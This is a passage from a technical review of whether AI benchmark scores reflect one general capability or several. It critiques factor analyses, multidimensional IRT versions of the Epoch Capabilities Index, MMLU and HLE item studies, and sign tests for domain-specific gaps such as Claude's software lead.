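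For total scores, the relevant comparison is between the hierarchical and correlated models. Both allow one ability per benchmark, but in the hierarchical model a single general factor has to explain all 15 correlations between those abilities, while the correlated model leaves them free. The hierarchical model had a CFI of 0.803, and the correlated model 0.804. Adding correlations to the bifactor model raised its CFI more, from 0.843 to 0.886, but the correlated bifactor model reached 0.869 even with shuffled labels. On these six benchmarks, one general factor therefore explains the relations between benchmarks about as well as more complicated structures do. However, the set has no image or agentic tasks, where a second dimension seems most likely.

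The benchmark factors reflect real differences in how models were trained. In a further regression that controlled for model size, models that used a chat template (a fixed format for conversations) scored much higher on the IFEval factor (coefficient +1.82) and lower on the MuSR factor (−1.03). Size mainly affected the general factor. The regression is observational, so the template may only be a sign of other choices the developers made.

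### Adding model size to the factor model

Kearns compared factor models with scaling laws, which predict performance from an AI model's size or training compute. Factor models don't include size, so their main factor may partly reflect it. Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws use principal components as capabilities, so they don't account for errors specific to one benchmark.

Kearns proposed a structured capabilities model that combines the two. Each AI model has several capabilities, and each capability depends on the logarithm of the model's parameter count plus its own deviation. The capabilities determine the benchmark scores through loadings, with a separate error for each benchmark. Kearns corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds.

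Every version had five factors and used the 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks. These are the results on the transformed scores:

| | CFI | RMSEA | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors, size ignored | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| Five factors that depend on size | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 |

Including size made both fit indices slightly worse but improved the AIC by about 3,300, which Kearns takes as support for the new model. Size predicts scores, so almost any model that uses it will assign the scores a higher probability. The gain in AIC therefore doesn't show that the new model estimates the five capabilities better.

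Kearns also reports that the structured model removes a dominant factor that looked like a proxy for size, but the change came from transforming the scores, not from adding size. On the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% in the structured model, and for 41%, 37% and 14% in the model that used transformed scores but ignored size. The split also depends on the rotation.

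For the prediction test, Kearns withheld one subtask at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. A regression fitted to the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld subtask then predicted the highest 20%. The mean squared error averaged 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference between the two methods was not significant (p = 0.64). Kearns's test treated the two methods' errors as independent, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. A paired test on the published errors is also not significant (p ≈ 0.18). One subtask, on working out when a person was free to go somewhere, accounts for 70% of the difference between the two methods' average errors.

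The thesis therefore gives weak evidence that one way of estimating several capabilities is better than another. It can't show that several are needed, because it never fits a one-factor model.

### The four-axis version of the ECI

The four-axis version of the ECI does include such a comparison. It grew out of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which added human test-takers to the one-dimensional scale. The new version uses multidimensional IRT, which replaces the single capability C with several abilities:

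expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the four a's are the benchmark's loadings, all positive. The difficulty d is the level the weighted sum must pass for the score to exceed the midpoint. The guessing floor c is fixed in advance, at 0.25 for questions with four options. The noise works as in Epoch AI's Bayesian version.

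The abilities can compensate for each other. If a benchmark has loadings of 1 and 0.5 on two abilities and zero on the others, a test-taker with abilities of 1 and 0 gets the same expected score as one with 0 and 2. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit didn't converge.

The Lab named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

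- Fluid Intelligence: the ARC-AGI and VPCT puzzles
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning: biology and chemistry questions, and FrontierMath
- Agentic Capabilities: long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index
- Legacy QA: older question-answering benchmarks, most of them nearly saturated

An average test-taker has only about six scores to estimate four abilities from, and repeated runs at first produced different axes. The Lab added two assumptions, or priors, to make the axes consistent. The first strictly orders some human groups on every axis. For example, a domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist, and a committee at least as good as its members. The second is a softer expectation that each release in a model family improves on the previous one, by more if more time has passed. Release dates therefore influence the ability estimates, which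 they don't in Epoch AI's index.

The Lab compared versions by leave-one-out prediction, which adds up the log of the probability that a model gives to each score when that score is left out:

| Version | Prediction compared with the final version | Different sets of axes across runs |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | −1,000 ± 33 | 1 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | −191 ± 14 | 2 |
| Four axes, no assumptions | −107 ± 18 | 2 |
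| Four axes, human ordering only | −109 ± 17 | 2 |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 0 | 1 |

The gain over one axis is about 30 times its standard error, so it isn't chance. It doesn't come mainly from the assumptions either, since four axes without them lose only about a tenth of it. The ordering of human groups did nothing for prediction. (These figures leave out the scores for which the leave-one-out calculation was unreliable. With every score included, the gain over one axis would be about 1,460.)

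It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the human test-takers, because the Lab didn't publish a fit without them. The data include 52 human scores for nine groups. If those alone produced the gain of 1,000, each would have to contribute about 19 on average, and a score that contributes 19 is more than 100 million times as probable under the four-axis model as under the one-axis model. That might be true of a few, such as average people's near-perfect score on VPCT, but many human scores don't conflict with a single scale. Most of the direct gain therefore probably comes from predicting AI models' scores.

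But human results also affect those predictions indirectly. One axis can't explain why people do well on ARC-AGI and badly on GPQA, so the fit has to compromise on the difficulty of such benchmarks or raise their noise levels, and either makes its predictions for AI models worse. For this reason, the Lab left eight benchmarks that are easy for people out of its own one-dimensional index. It put them back to compare one axis with four, so the comparison included data it already considered unsuitable for a one-axis model.

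Near-duplicates in the data may also favour extra axes. Each reasoning setting of an AI model counts as a separate test-taker, so when a score is left out, the same model's score at another setting is often still in the data. Some benchmarks also overlap. GPQA Diamond is included along with its biology and chemistry subsets, which partly define the science axis. The Legacy QA axis may reflect age more than skill, because the eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no scores from models released after mid-2024.

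The Agentic Capabilities axis is better evidence about differences among AI models than about people, because there are very few human scores on agentic tasks. The position of people on this axis is therefore very uncertain. Four of the ten final runs placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on it than the other six did, and also placed 18 older or small AI models differently. The two solutions explained the scores equally well. The best AI models have probably passed average people on Fluid Intelligence in the solution from the six runs, but they haven't in the solution from the four.

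The Lab published no two-axis fit, so the gain from one axis to four doesn't show that four are necessary. No one appears to have published a comparison of one-factor and two-factor models on the ECI's data with the human scores removed. This would be straightforward to run, preferably with one reasoning setting per AI model and whole model families held out.

### One factor against two on AI models alone

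*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) directly compares models with one factor and with several on a different set of scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the model-by-benchmark table. They kept one setting per model and one version of each benchmark because near-duplicates would have made prediction too easy.

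They hid some of the scores and filled the gaps by matrix completion, which approximates the score matrix with a chosen number of factors. The median percentage error on the hidden scores was lowest with two factors and rose when they added more, for both raw scores and log-odds. With log-odds, two factors were also best for predicting newer models' scores from older models' scores. This is the clearest evidence, with no human test-takers involved, that a second factor improves predictions for AI models.

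Their other argument, that two components explain over 90% of the variance in every complete block of the matrix, is much weaker. The blocks range from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on 13. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two components would explain a large share of the variance even in random data. In three of the four blocks, the first component alone explains 86% to 90% of the variance.

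The final prediction tool, BenchPress, describes each model with three numbers, an overall offset and a value for each of two factors. Its median error was 4.6 points. Running the same benchmark with different software can shift a score by more than 5 points, so further factors may have little left to explain in scores from such mixed sources.

The meaning of the second factor is less clear. Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret it as a contrast between domains, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and agentic web search at the other. But the five models that score lowest on it are GPT-5.4, which is among the five strongest on the first factor, and four small or weak models. The five that score highest are Llama 4 Maverick and four Claude models released between 2024 and 2025, most of which fall between those extremes in capability. The benchmarks at the coding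 end include short programming exercises that are easy for current models, while those at the other end include difficult contests from 2026. This pattern suggests that the second factor reflects benchmark difficulty, although converting the scores to log-odds should have removed much of that effect.

Claude models from the same period score high on both this factor and Epoch AI's "Claudiness". But agentic tasks and hard mathematics are at opposite ends of "Claudiness", whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos found agentic search and competition mathematics at the same end of their factor.

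## Checking the questions inside a benchmark as well as its total score

Most of the studies so far treated each benchmark as one score. That score is a sum over many questions, and the same answers can look one-dimensional in the total scores but multidimensional in the individual questions, or the reverse.

### How adding up questions changes the correlations

Suppose a coding benchmark and a maths benchmark have 100 questions each. General ability accounts for 10% of the variance in each answer, skill in the benchmark's subject for 2%, and luck and other question-specific factors for the remaining 88%. Two questions then correlate at 0.12 if they come from the same benchmark and at 0.10 if they don't, a difference that is very hard to notice.

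The gap is much clearer in the totals. The variance of a total is 100 (one unit per question) plus 0.12 for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of questions, which comes to 1,288. The covariance between the two totals is 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000, so they correlate at 1,000 ÷ 1,288 = 0.78. Without the subject skills, they would correlate at 0.92. Adding up the question scores mostly cancels the luck, which raises the subject skill's share of the variance from 2% to 16%.

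Now suppose there are no subject skills, but ten of the coding questions are about the same long program. Familiarity with the program accounts for 30% of the variance in each of the ten answers, and any two of them correlate at 0.40. But it contributes only 30 of the 1,117 units of variance in the coding total, or less than 3%. Someone analyzing the individual questions would find a strong second factor that barely shows up in the totals.

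For an index built from total scores, like the ECI, only skills broad enough to affect a total matter much. The individual questions matter more for testing whether a single benchmark measures one thing.

### Local dependence and tetrachoric correlation

The ten questions about one program show local dependence, meaning that among models of equal ability, those that answer one of the questions correctly are more likely than the rest to answer another correctly. Shared wording, answer format or source can have the same effect. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that local dependence can arise even when a model answers each question separately, with no memory of the others, as language models usually do, because two answers may still depend on some further factor that both questions share. An analyst can test for local dependence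 by adding a residual covariance between two questions to the statistical model and checking whether the fit improves, as *AI Cartography* does.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) measured local dependence on five older benchmarks, with at least 3,467 models each, using Q3, the correlation between two questions' prediction errors. The share of question pairs with a Q3 more than 0.20 above the average ranged from 0.2% for GSM8K to 2.1% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The paper attributes these pairs to shared templates or topics, and treats an average Q3 near zero as a sign that local independence holds reasonably well. The average is weak evidence because estimating ability from the same answers pushes it towards zero. The 0.20 threshold would catch near-duplicate questions but miss a weak skill that affects half the benchmark. In the invented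 example, the subject skills raise each correlation by only 0.02.

Ordinary correlations can also understate how closely two questions are related when answers are marked only right or wrong. Suppose that 80% of models solve an easy question, 20% solve a hard one, and every model that solves the hard one also solves the easy one. A single ability could explain all the answers, yet the ordinary correlation is only 0.25. A tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that a continuous, normally distributed quantity underlies each answer and that the model answers correctly when the quantity exceeds a threshold. The share of models that answer a question correctly determines its threshold. The analyst then finds the correlation between the two hidden quantities that best reproduces how many models got both questions right, both wrong, or only one right. In this example, that correlation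 is 1.

The estimate depends on four counts, so it becomes very unstable when there are few models and one of the counts is zero.

### Eight domains in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam sorts its questions into eight domains, such as mathematics, chemistry and engineering, and people often treat the domain scores as measures of separate capabilities. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested whether models' answers support this interpretation. They gave 37 models the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions and kept the 29 that gave usable answers to at least 95% of them. They dropped 85 questions that none of the 29 answered correctly, which left 428.

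Confirmatory factor analysis with a factor for each domain would have been the natural method, but 29 models were too few. On average, only about five of them solved a given question. Even if two such questions were unrelated, there would be a 36% chance that no model solved both, and the estimated tetrachoric correlation would then be at or near −1. The 428 questions form 91,378 pairs, and because the method estimates each pair's correlation separately, the estimates can be inconsistent with each other. The resulting correlation table implied that some weighted sums of questions had zero or negative variance, so any fit indices calculated from it would have been invalid.

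Sharma and colleagues instead fitted an IRT model with one ability and subtracted the correlations it implied from the observed ones. If the domains required separate abilities, the residual correlations should be higher between questions from the same domain than between questions from different domains. They averaged −0.462 within domains and −0.466 between them. Both averages are far below zero because the implied correlations are on the tetrachoric scale, while the observed ones are ordinary correlations between right-or-wrong answers. The conversion also appears to leave out a constant of about 1.7, which would make the implied correlations too high. Only the gap between the averages is informative, and it is 0.016 standard deviations.

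To find out what gap to expect by chance, they simulated 29 models with a single ability answering questions that matched the real ones in estimated difficulty, then ran the same analysis on the simulated answers. Only 5% of the simulated gaps exceeded 0.047, so the real gap was within the range expected by chance. A second test gave a similar result. Domain labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the first three principal components of the questions' answer patterns, which was above the 3.1% average in the one-ability simulations but below the 4.2% cutoff.

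A third test, however, gave evidence against a single ability. For each pair of domains, Sharma and colleagues correlated the models' ranks in one domain with their ranks in the other. The median correlation was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in the one-ability simulations, and only 0.6% of the simulations gave a value as low as the real one. This result would still be significant after correcting for the study's four tests. The fourth test, on ability estimates from single domains, found nothing unusual.

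### What 29 models can reveal

Sharma and colleagues also simulated models with two or three domain abilities, to see how often each test would detect them. The ranges cover the two versions:

| True correlation between the abilities | Detected by domain labels' share of variation | Detected by residual correlations | Detected by ranks across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 26–37% | 13–14% |
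| 0.8 | 79% | 55–72% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 72–87% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 84–97% | 80–97% |

So the study is good evidence against broad domain abilities that correlate at 0.7 or less, and fairly good evidence at 0.8. It can't distinguish a correlation of 0.9 from a single ability. It also provides little evidence about skills that cut across the domains, such as calculation as opposed to recall, because every test relies on the domain labels. It can't identify particular pairs of dependent questions either, because with 29 models, chance alone produces correlations between about −0.37 and 0.37. The comparison of domains works only because it averages over thousands of pairs.

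The low correlation between ranks is harder to explain. A median of 0.43 is typical of abilities that correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, but the test of how much variation the domain labels explain would almost certainly have detected such abilities. One possible reason is that the simulation drew abilities from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real ones, whereas most real models were bunched together. The middle 80% were between −1.14 and −0.26 on the ability scale, with one outlier at about −1.8 and the two or three strongest models above 0. If these few models account for much of the spread, the simulated models were easier to rank than the real ones, and a single ability could produce a median well below 0.68.

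Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found similar problems more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* In 18,000 simulation conditions based on six benchmarks, the methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the domain scores don't justify claims about distinct capabilities. That seems right for this part of the exam, but this part makes up only about a fifth of the questions and excludes all those that need a written answer or an image.

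### One-factor residuals in 57 MMLU subjects

MMLU contains 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and thousands of models have answered them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combines two sources of these results. For about 6,480 open models, an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option. For 79 models, HELM recorded only whether each answer was right. The paper's main contribution is a fractional-response IRT method that puts both kinds of data on one scale.

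As a separate check, Takayama and Shimizu fitted one factor to the correlations between questions within each subject and calculated the SRMR, the typical size of the residuals. They used tetrachoric correlations for the right-or-wrong answers and rank-based correlations for the probabilities.

| Subject | SRMR, about 6,480 models | SRMR, 79 models |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 0.068 (lowest) | 0.456 |
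| Sociology | 0.076 | 0.604 |
| Virology | 0.085 | 0.639 (highest) |
| College mathematics | 0.138 | 0.264 (lowest) |
| High school mathematics | 0.172 | 0.274 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.188 | 0.312 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.197 (highest) | 0.320 |

In the large sample, 11 of the 57 subjects meet the rule-of-thumb cutoff of about 0.08. Sampling error is only around 0.01 per correlation, so the misfit in the other 46 is real. But many of the models are variants of one another, so some of the misfit may reflect patterns specific to a few model families. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against average probability for one subject, most models derived from Mistral fell on a separate curve.

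The figures from the 79 HELM models are mostly noise. The three subjects that fit worst in the large sample are among the four that fit best in this small one. This is probably because the HELM models make few mistakes in the easier subjects, so some of the four counts used to calculate a tetrachoric correlation are at or near zero. An analyst with only the HELM data might conclude that virology needs several factors and that college mathematics comes closest to needing only one.

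Answer format also affects how dominant the first factor looks. Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 models with a single ability. The first principal component explained 49% of the variance when they used right-or-wrong answers and 100% when they used exact probabilities. So about half the variance can fall outside the first component even when there is no second ability.

A low SRMR does not show that better models do better on every question, because the one-factor model allows negative loadings (the paper notes this in a footnote). Suppose three questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.5. One factor reproduces their correlations (0.64, −0.40 and −0.40) perfectly, so the SRMR is zero, yet stronger models do worse on the third question, perhaps because its answer key is wrong. The main IRT fit didn't allow negative slopes, and it gave 3,697 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, about a quarter, a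 slope of exactly zero. On those questions, the fit showed no tendency for better models to give the correct answer more probability.

### How small a difference a large sample can detect

With enough models, an analyst can distinguish two abilities even when they are nearly identical. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted an IRT model with two abilities, one for STEM subjects and one for all other subjects, to the answers of 1,000 open models. The estimated correlation between the abilities was 0.965, with practically no chance that the true value was above 0.99. The two-ability model also predicted hidden answers better than a one-ability model did, by about eight standard errors. But the improvement was small, with a total gain in log-probability of 243.6 over roughly 700,000 hidden answers, or about 0.0003 per answer.

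Paquin and Jain argue that the overall score misleads people who need a model for STEM work, because 22% of the top 50 models overall are not in the top 50 for STEM. Their own controls weaken this argument. Random sets of questions as large as the STEM set displaced 14.4% of the top 50, and random sets of whole subjects displaced 22.4%, so the STEM figure is what one would expect from any similar group of subjects. Picking whole subjects changed the ranking more than picking the same number of scattered questions, which suggests that questions within a subject are locally dependent.

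Paquin and Jain put the effective number of independent questions closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of questions, because questions in a subject share a topic, source, authorship and format. In their main test, they checked whether the same features of the text make questions difficult in STEM and in other subjects. The test statistic was 138 when they treated every question as independent and 28 when they grouped questions by subject. The result was no longer significant in a stricter version of the grouped test (p = 0.06). The 1,000 models also overlap, since they include only 50 combinations of model family and size.

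### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao proposed a single number for how many independent signals a set of scores contains:

effective dimensionality (ED) = (sum of the eigenvalues)² ÷ sum of the squared eigenvalues

Effective dimensionality (ED) equals 1 if one component captures all the variance and k if k components share it equally. Across 4,576 models, the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard had an ED of 1.66, which Sha and Zhao describe as roughly two effective axes. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96, which stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups of models. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, the instruction-following test, changed it by 0.30.

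The overlap between BBH and MMLU-Pro is convincing, and it means that an average of the six scores counts nearly the same ranking twice. An ED of 1.66 is not evidence of a second factor, however. For p standardised benchmarks the formula reduces to

ED = p ÷ [1 + (p − 1) × average squared correlation]

so the ED depends only on how strong the correlations are, and not on their pattern. The worked example with four benchmarks has one factor and an ED of 2.04. Raising the correlation between its two coding benchmarks from 0.42 to 0.62 adds a second factor but lowers the ED to 1.93. If the six leaderboard scores are standardised, an ED of 1.66 means that they typically correlate at about 0.72, which one factor could easily produce.

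When answers are scored right or wrong, the ED usually far overstates the number of skills. In simulations where Sha and Zhao knew the true number of dimensions, it was 1.5 to 8 times too large. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks, had an ED of 29, but only eight components were larger than those in shuffled data, and at most two reappeared reliably when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves. They recommend using the ED to spot redundant benchmarks, not to count abilities.

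They also claim that aggregated scores inflate apparent dimensionality by up to five times. This figure comes from one benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly. The second component explained 26% of the variance in the benchmark's 20 category scores but only 5% of the variance in answers to its 1,000 questions. The fivefold difference is in one component's share of the variance, not in the number of dimensions.

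Elsewhere in the same paper, aggregation has the opposite effect and lowers the ED. MMLU-Pro had an ED of 1.1 across its 14 subject scores, but across individual questions it had an ED of 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 with 118 models. Much of that increase is probably noise, since completely random answers would give EDs of about 47 and 117. The six leaderboard scores had an ED of 1.7, while the 43 subtasks that make them up had an ED of 4.5, though the subtask figure comes from a much smaller set of models.

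Both effects occur together in the invented coding and maths benchmarks. Combining the scores on their 200 questions into two totals raises the second component's share of the variance from 1.4% to 11% and lowers the ED from 58 to 1.2, even though the skills are the same.

A fairer test would simulate answers to the same questions assuming a single factor, add them up into the same categories, and compare the real second component with the simulated one at each level. This requires every AI model's answer to every question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a rigorous science of AI evaluation depends on such data.

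## Testing whether a sub-skill moves apart from the overall index

Factor analysis looks for a second dimension in a whole table of scores. A simpler approach is to follow one developer's models from release to release and compare their scores in one domain, such as mathematics, with their overall index. Analysts can ask two things about such a series:

- **Persistent gap:** do the developer's models regularly score higher (or lower) in the domain than their index would suggest?
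- **Decline:** does the domain score ever fall from one release to the next while the index rises?

A skill can stay below the overall index without declining. If a developer's three releases have an index of 140, 150 and 160 and maths scores of 135, 145 and 155, maths is 5 points below the index each time but still improves. A persistent gap like this means knowing the developer would improve predictions of the maths score. A real decline is a bigger problem for a one-dimensional index, because the skill got worse while the models improved overall.

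### Counting the signs of the gaps

For each release, the gap is the domain score minus the overall index. If there is only one capability, the gap is noise and should be positive about as often as negative. The sign test counts the positive gaps and compares the count with what a fair coin would produce.

Suppose that eight of a developer's nine releases have positive gaps. There are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sequences of nine coin tosses. Nine of them contain exactly eight heads and one contains nine, so the chance of at least eight heads is 10 ÷ 512. The analyst would have been just as interested in eight negative gaps, so the two-sided p-value is double that:

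p = 2 × 10 ÷ 512 = 0.039

In a short series, nearly all the gaps must have the same sign for the result to reach the usual 5% level. Five releases are too few, since even five gaps with the same sign give p = 0.06. The minimum is six out of six, nine out of ten, or twelve out of fifteen.

The test ignores the size of the gaps, so one extreme score can't dominate the result, but this also discards information. If a developer's true lead in a domain is 2 points and the noise in each gap has a standard deviation of 2 points, each gap has an 84% chance of being positive. Nine releases will then produce at least eight positive gaps only 57% of the time. A t-test, which also uses the sizes of the gaps, would detect the lead about three-quarters of the time.

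A baseline of one half is right only if gaps in general are centred on zero. They may not be, for example if the domain scores and the index come from slightly different statistical methods. If 65% of other developers' models also had positive gaps, the chance of at least eight positive gaps in nine would be 12%, compared with 2% for a fair coin. Taking the baseline from other developers' models with a similar index is therefore safer. Running many tests also makes a chance result more likely. Testing two domains for five developers takes ten tests, and if these were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one reached p = 0.039 by luck.

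### Why half is the wrong baseline for declines

If there is only one capability and it is improving, the domain score should usually rise when the index rises. Noise in both scores should still make it fall sometimes, but much less than half the time. Half is therefore the wrong baseline for a count of how often the domain score fell while the index rose.

Suppose that the true gain from one release to the next is 3 points, and that the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3. The measured change is

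change = 3 + noise in the new score − noise in the old score

The variances of the two noise terms add up to 9 + 9 = 18, so the change has a standard deviation of 4.24. A decline requires the change to be at least 3 ÷ 4.24 = 0.71 standard deviations below its average. For normally distributed noise, the chance of that is 24%. The baseline varies a lot with the gain and the noise:

| True gain between releases | Chance of a decline, noise of 1.5 points | Chance of a decline, noise of 3 points |
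|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32% | 41% |
| 3 points | 8% | 24% |
| 6 points | 0.2% | 8% |

These values are realistic for the ECI. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gain of 3 points takes about two and a half months. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for four reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 range from 2.8 points wide for o1 to 5.1 for o1-mini, which implies that noise in the general index has a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 to 1.5 points. A domain score based on a quarter as many benchmarks would be about twice as noisy.

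Suppose a domain score falls in five of nine successive changes. That is unremarkable against a baseline of 50%. With a baseline of 24%, five or more declines would happen only about 4% of the time if the changes were independent, so the result is evidence against one dimension. It would also be a mistake to treat any decline as evidence of a separate skill, because one dimension predicts about two declines in nine changes.

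The observed rise in the index tends to overstate the true gain, which is unknown. Analysts looking for declines select the releases at which the index rose, and some of those rises are partly luck. The real baseline is therefore higher than one calculated from the observed gains.

One large decline can be stronger evidence than several small ones. With a gain of 3 and noise of 3, a fall of 4 points or more happens about 5% of the time.

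### Three ways the count can mislead

**Successive changes share a measurement.** Every release except the first and last is the end of one change and the start of the next. A single lucky maths score will therefore show up as a leap followed by a decline. If the noise is the same for every release and the true gain is constant, successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. In the example with a gain of 3 and noise of 3, two declines in a row happen 1.6% of the time, whereas treating the changes as independent would give 24% × 24%, or 5.8%. By a rough calculation, five or more declines in nine changes happen about 1% of the time, compared with 4% if the changes were independent.

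The ordinary calculation would therefore miss some real declines in this example. An analyst can avoid the overlap by comparing separate pairs of releases (the first with the second, the third with the fourth), but that leaves only five changes from ten releases. A better solution is to simulate the whole series many times, assuming a single capability, and count the declines in each simulation.

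**Releases in a family are not independent.** Developers often release several sizes of a model at once, and reuse data and methods from one generation to the next. Suppose a developer's nine releases are three generations of three similar models, and the gaps within a generation always have the same sign. Nine positive gaps would then be equivalent to three heads in three tosses, and the p-value would be 0.25 rather than 0.004.

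How much this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a developer's existing models are better at coding than expected from their index, it doesn't matter that later models inherited this strength from earlier ones. But it matters if their shared advantage comes from something other than skill, such as testing software that happens to suit them. Averaging the gaps within each generation before counting the signs is a reasonable minimum.

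**The index contains the domain.** Suppose, as an approximation, that the index is a weighted average in which software benchmarks have 30% of the weight. Then

software score − index = 0.7 × (software score − score on everything else)

The overlap shrinks the gap but doesn't change its sign, so it does little harm to a test for a persistent gap in software. It does more harm to a test that counts releases where software declines while the index rises. If a new release is 4 points worse at software and 1 point better at everything else, the index falls by 0.5, so the analyst doesn't count the decline.

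The overlap can also create a gap in a different domain. If a model is 6 points better than its peers at software and equal to them at everything else, its index is 1.8 points higher than theirs. Its maths score is then 1.8 points below its index, even though it is no worse at maths than they are. A software lead and a maths deficit in the same family are therefore not separate findings.

An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing the domain with an index computed without it. Ideally, the analyst would also re-estimate the difficulties of the remaining benchmarks without the domain's scores. When testing for a maths deficit in a model family that is unusually good at software, the analyst should leave both domains out of the comparison index. Leaving out domains makes the index noisier because it relies on fewer benchmarks.

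### How Epoch AI calculates domain scores

As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the maths and software engineering versions use subsets of the benchmarks in the general index. Epoch AI takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and holds them fixed. It then re-estimates only the capability of each model, by finding the value that brings the ECI's S-shaped formula closest to the model's scores in that domain. (A small penalty discourages extreme values.)

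For example, the formula predicts that a model with a general ECI of 155 will score 62% and 38% on two maths benchmarks with difficulties of 150 and 160, both with a slope of 0.1. If the model actually scores 73% and 50%, its Math-ECI is 160, the capability that fits both scores. It performs on maths like a typical model with an index of 160, and must do less well on other benchmarks for its general index to be only 155.

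Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in the domain, compared with four for the general index. To get a 90% interval, it repeatedly draws plausible benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit, resamples the model's scores in the domain with replacement, and refits the capability. This typically produces 10,000 estimates, and the interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile.

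Resampling works poorly when there are only two scores. Half of the samples contain both benchmarks, a quarter contain only the first and a quarter only the second. The interval therefore runs roughly from one benchmark's capability estimate to the other's, plus some uncertainty about the benchmarks themselves. If the two estimates agree, the interval will be narrow, even though a third benchmark might have given a very different estimate.

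#### Why the scores can't be used to compare long-run growth

Epoch AI warns against plotting Math-ECI and SWE-ECI (the software engineering version) over time to see which skill is growing faster, because its method scales all the domains to rise at about the same pace as the general index.

Suppose the typical new model gains 10 points on the general index each year. Its log-odds of success rise by 2 on maths benchmarks and by 1 on software benchmarks, so progress in maths is twice as fast by that measure. The general fit has only one capability score per model, so it fits the difference with a slope of 0.2 for the maths benchmarks and 0.1 for the software benchmarks. Refitting capability separately for each subject with these slopes then gives a gain of 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points in maths and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 points in software, which hides the faster progress in maths.

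Epoch AI also rescales the results to the usual fixed points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. If it does this separately in each domain, as its description implies, the difference between those two models is 20 points in every domain by definition. Rescaling could also change the signs of other models' gaps. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a software score of 134 before rescaling and GPT-5 had 150, stretching the 16-point difference to 20 would raise a later model from 160 to 162.5. Every model above 150 would gain in the same way, regardless of developer, and a sign test could falsely indicate a persistent lead. This is another reason to take the baseline from other developers' models.

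The domain scores can still show a sudden jump by one model, or a model family moving from below its overall index to above it. The scores are relative to other AI models, so they don't measure how hard the tasks are for people.

The cybersecurity version works differently because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI adds 34 of them and refits everything together before estimating the domain scores. The published general index is therefore close to one computed without cybersecurity, which removes most of the overlap, although the two scales come from separate fits. In October 2026, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on cybersecurity and 169 on the general index. For that pair, the general index alone is enough to predict how the models compare on cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart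 warn that some cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

### Claude's software lead and maths deficit

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) gives the clearest published example of a persistent gap. It compares the general, maths and software scores of Anthropic's Claude models that have at least two benchmarks in each domain. Claude models scored higher on software engineering than on their general index in most generations, including recent ones. They scored lower on maths, but that gap may be narrowing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had maths scores (Math-ECI) within 1 point of their general index, while earlier models had larger gaps.

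Epoch AI describes the pattern but doesn't report a sign test, and the other AI benchmark studies discussed so far use factor models and predictions instead of counting signs. Positive gaps in "most generations" might or might not be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Eight positive gaps out of ten would give a p-value of 0.11, and nine out of ten would give 0.02.

The recent maths gaps of less than 1 point are smaller than the uncertainty in the general index alone, so their signs are mostly chance. A sign test would still give them the same weight as earlier gaps of several points. If the maths deficit has closed, testing the whole series would mix an old difference with recent noise. Plotting the gaps with their uncertainty intervals would be more informative.

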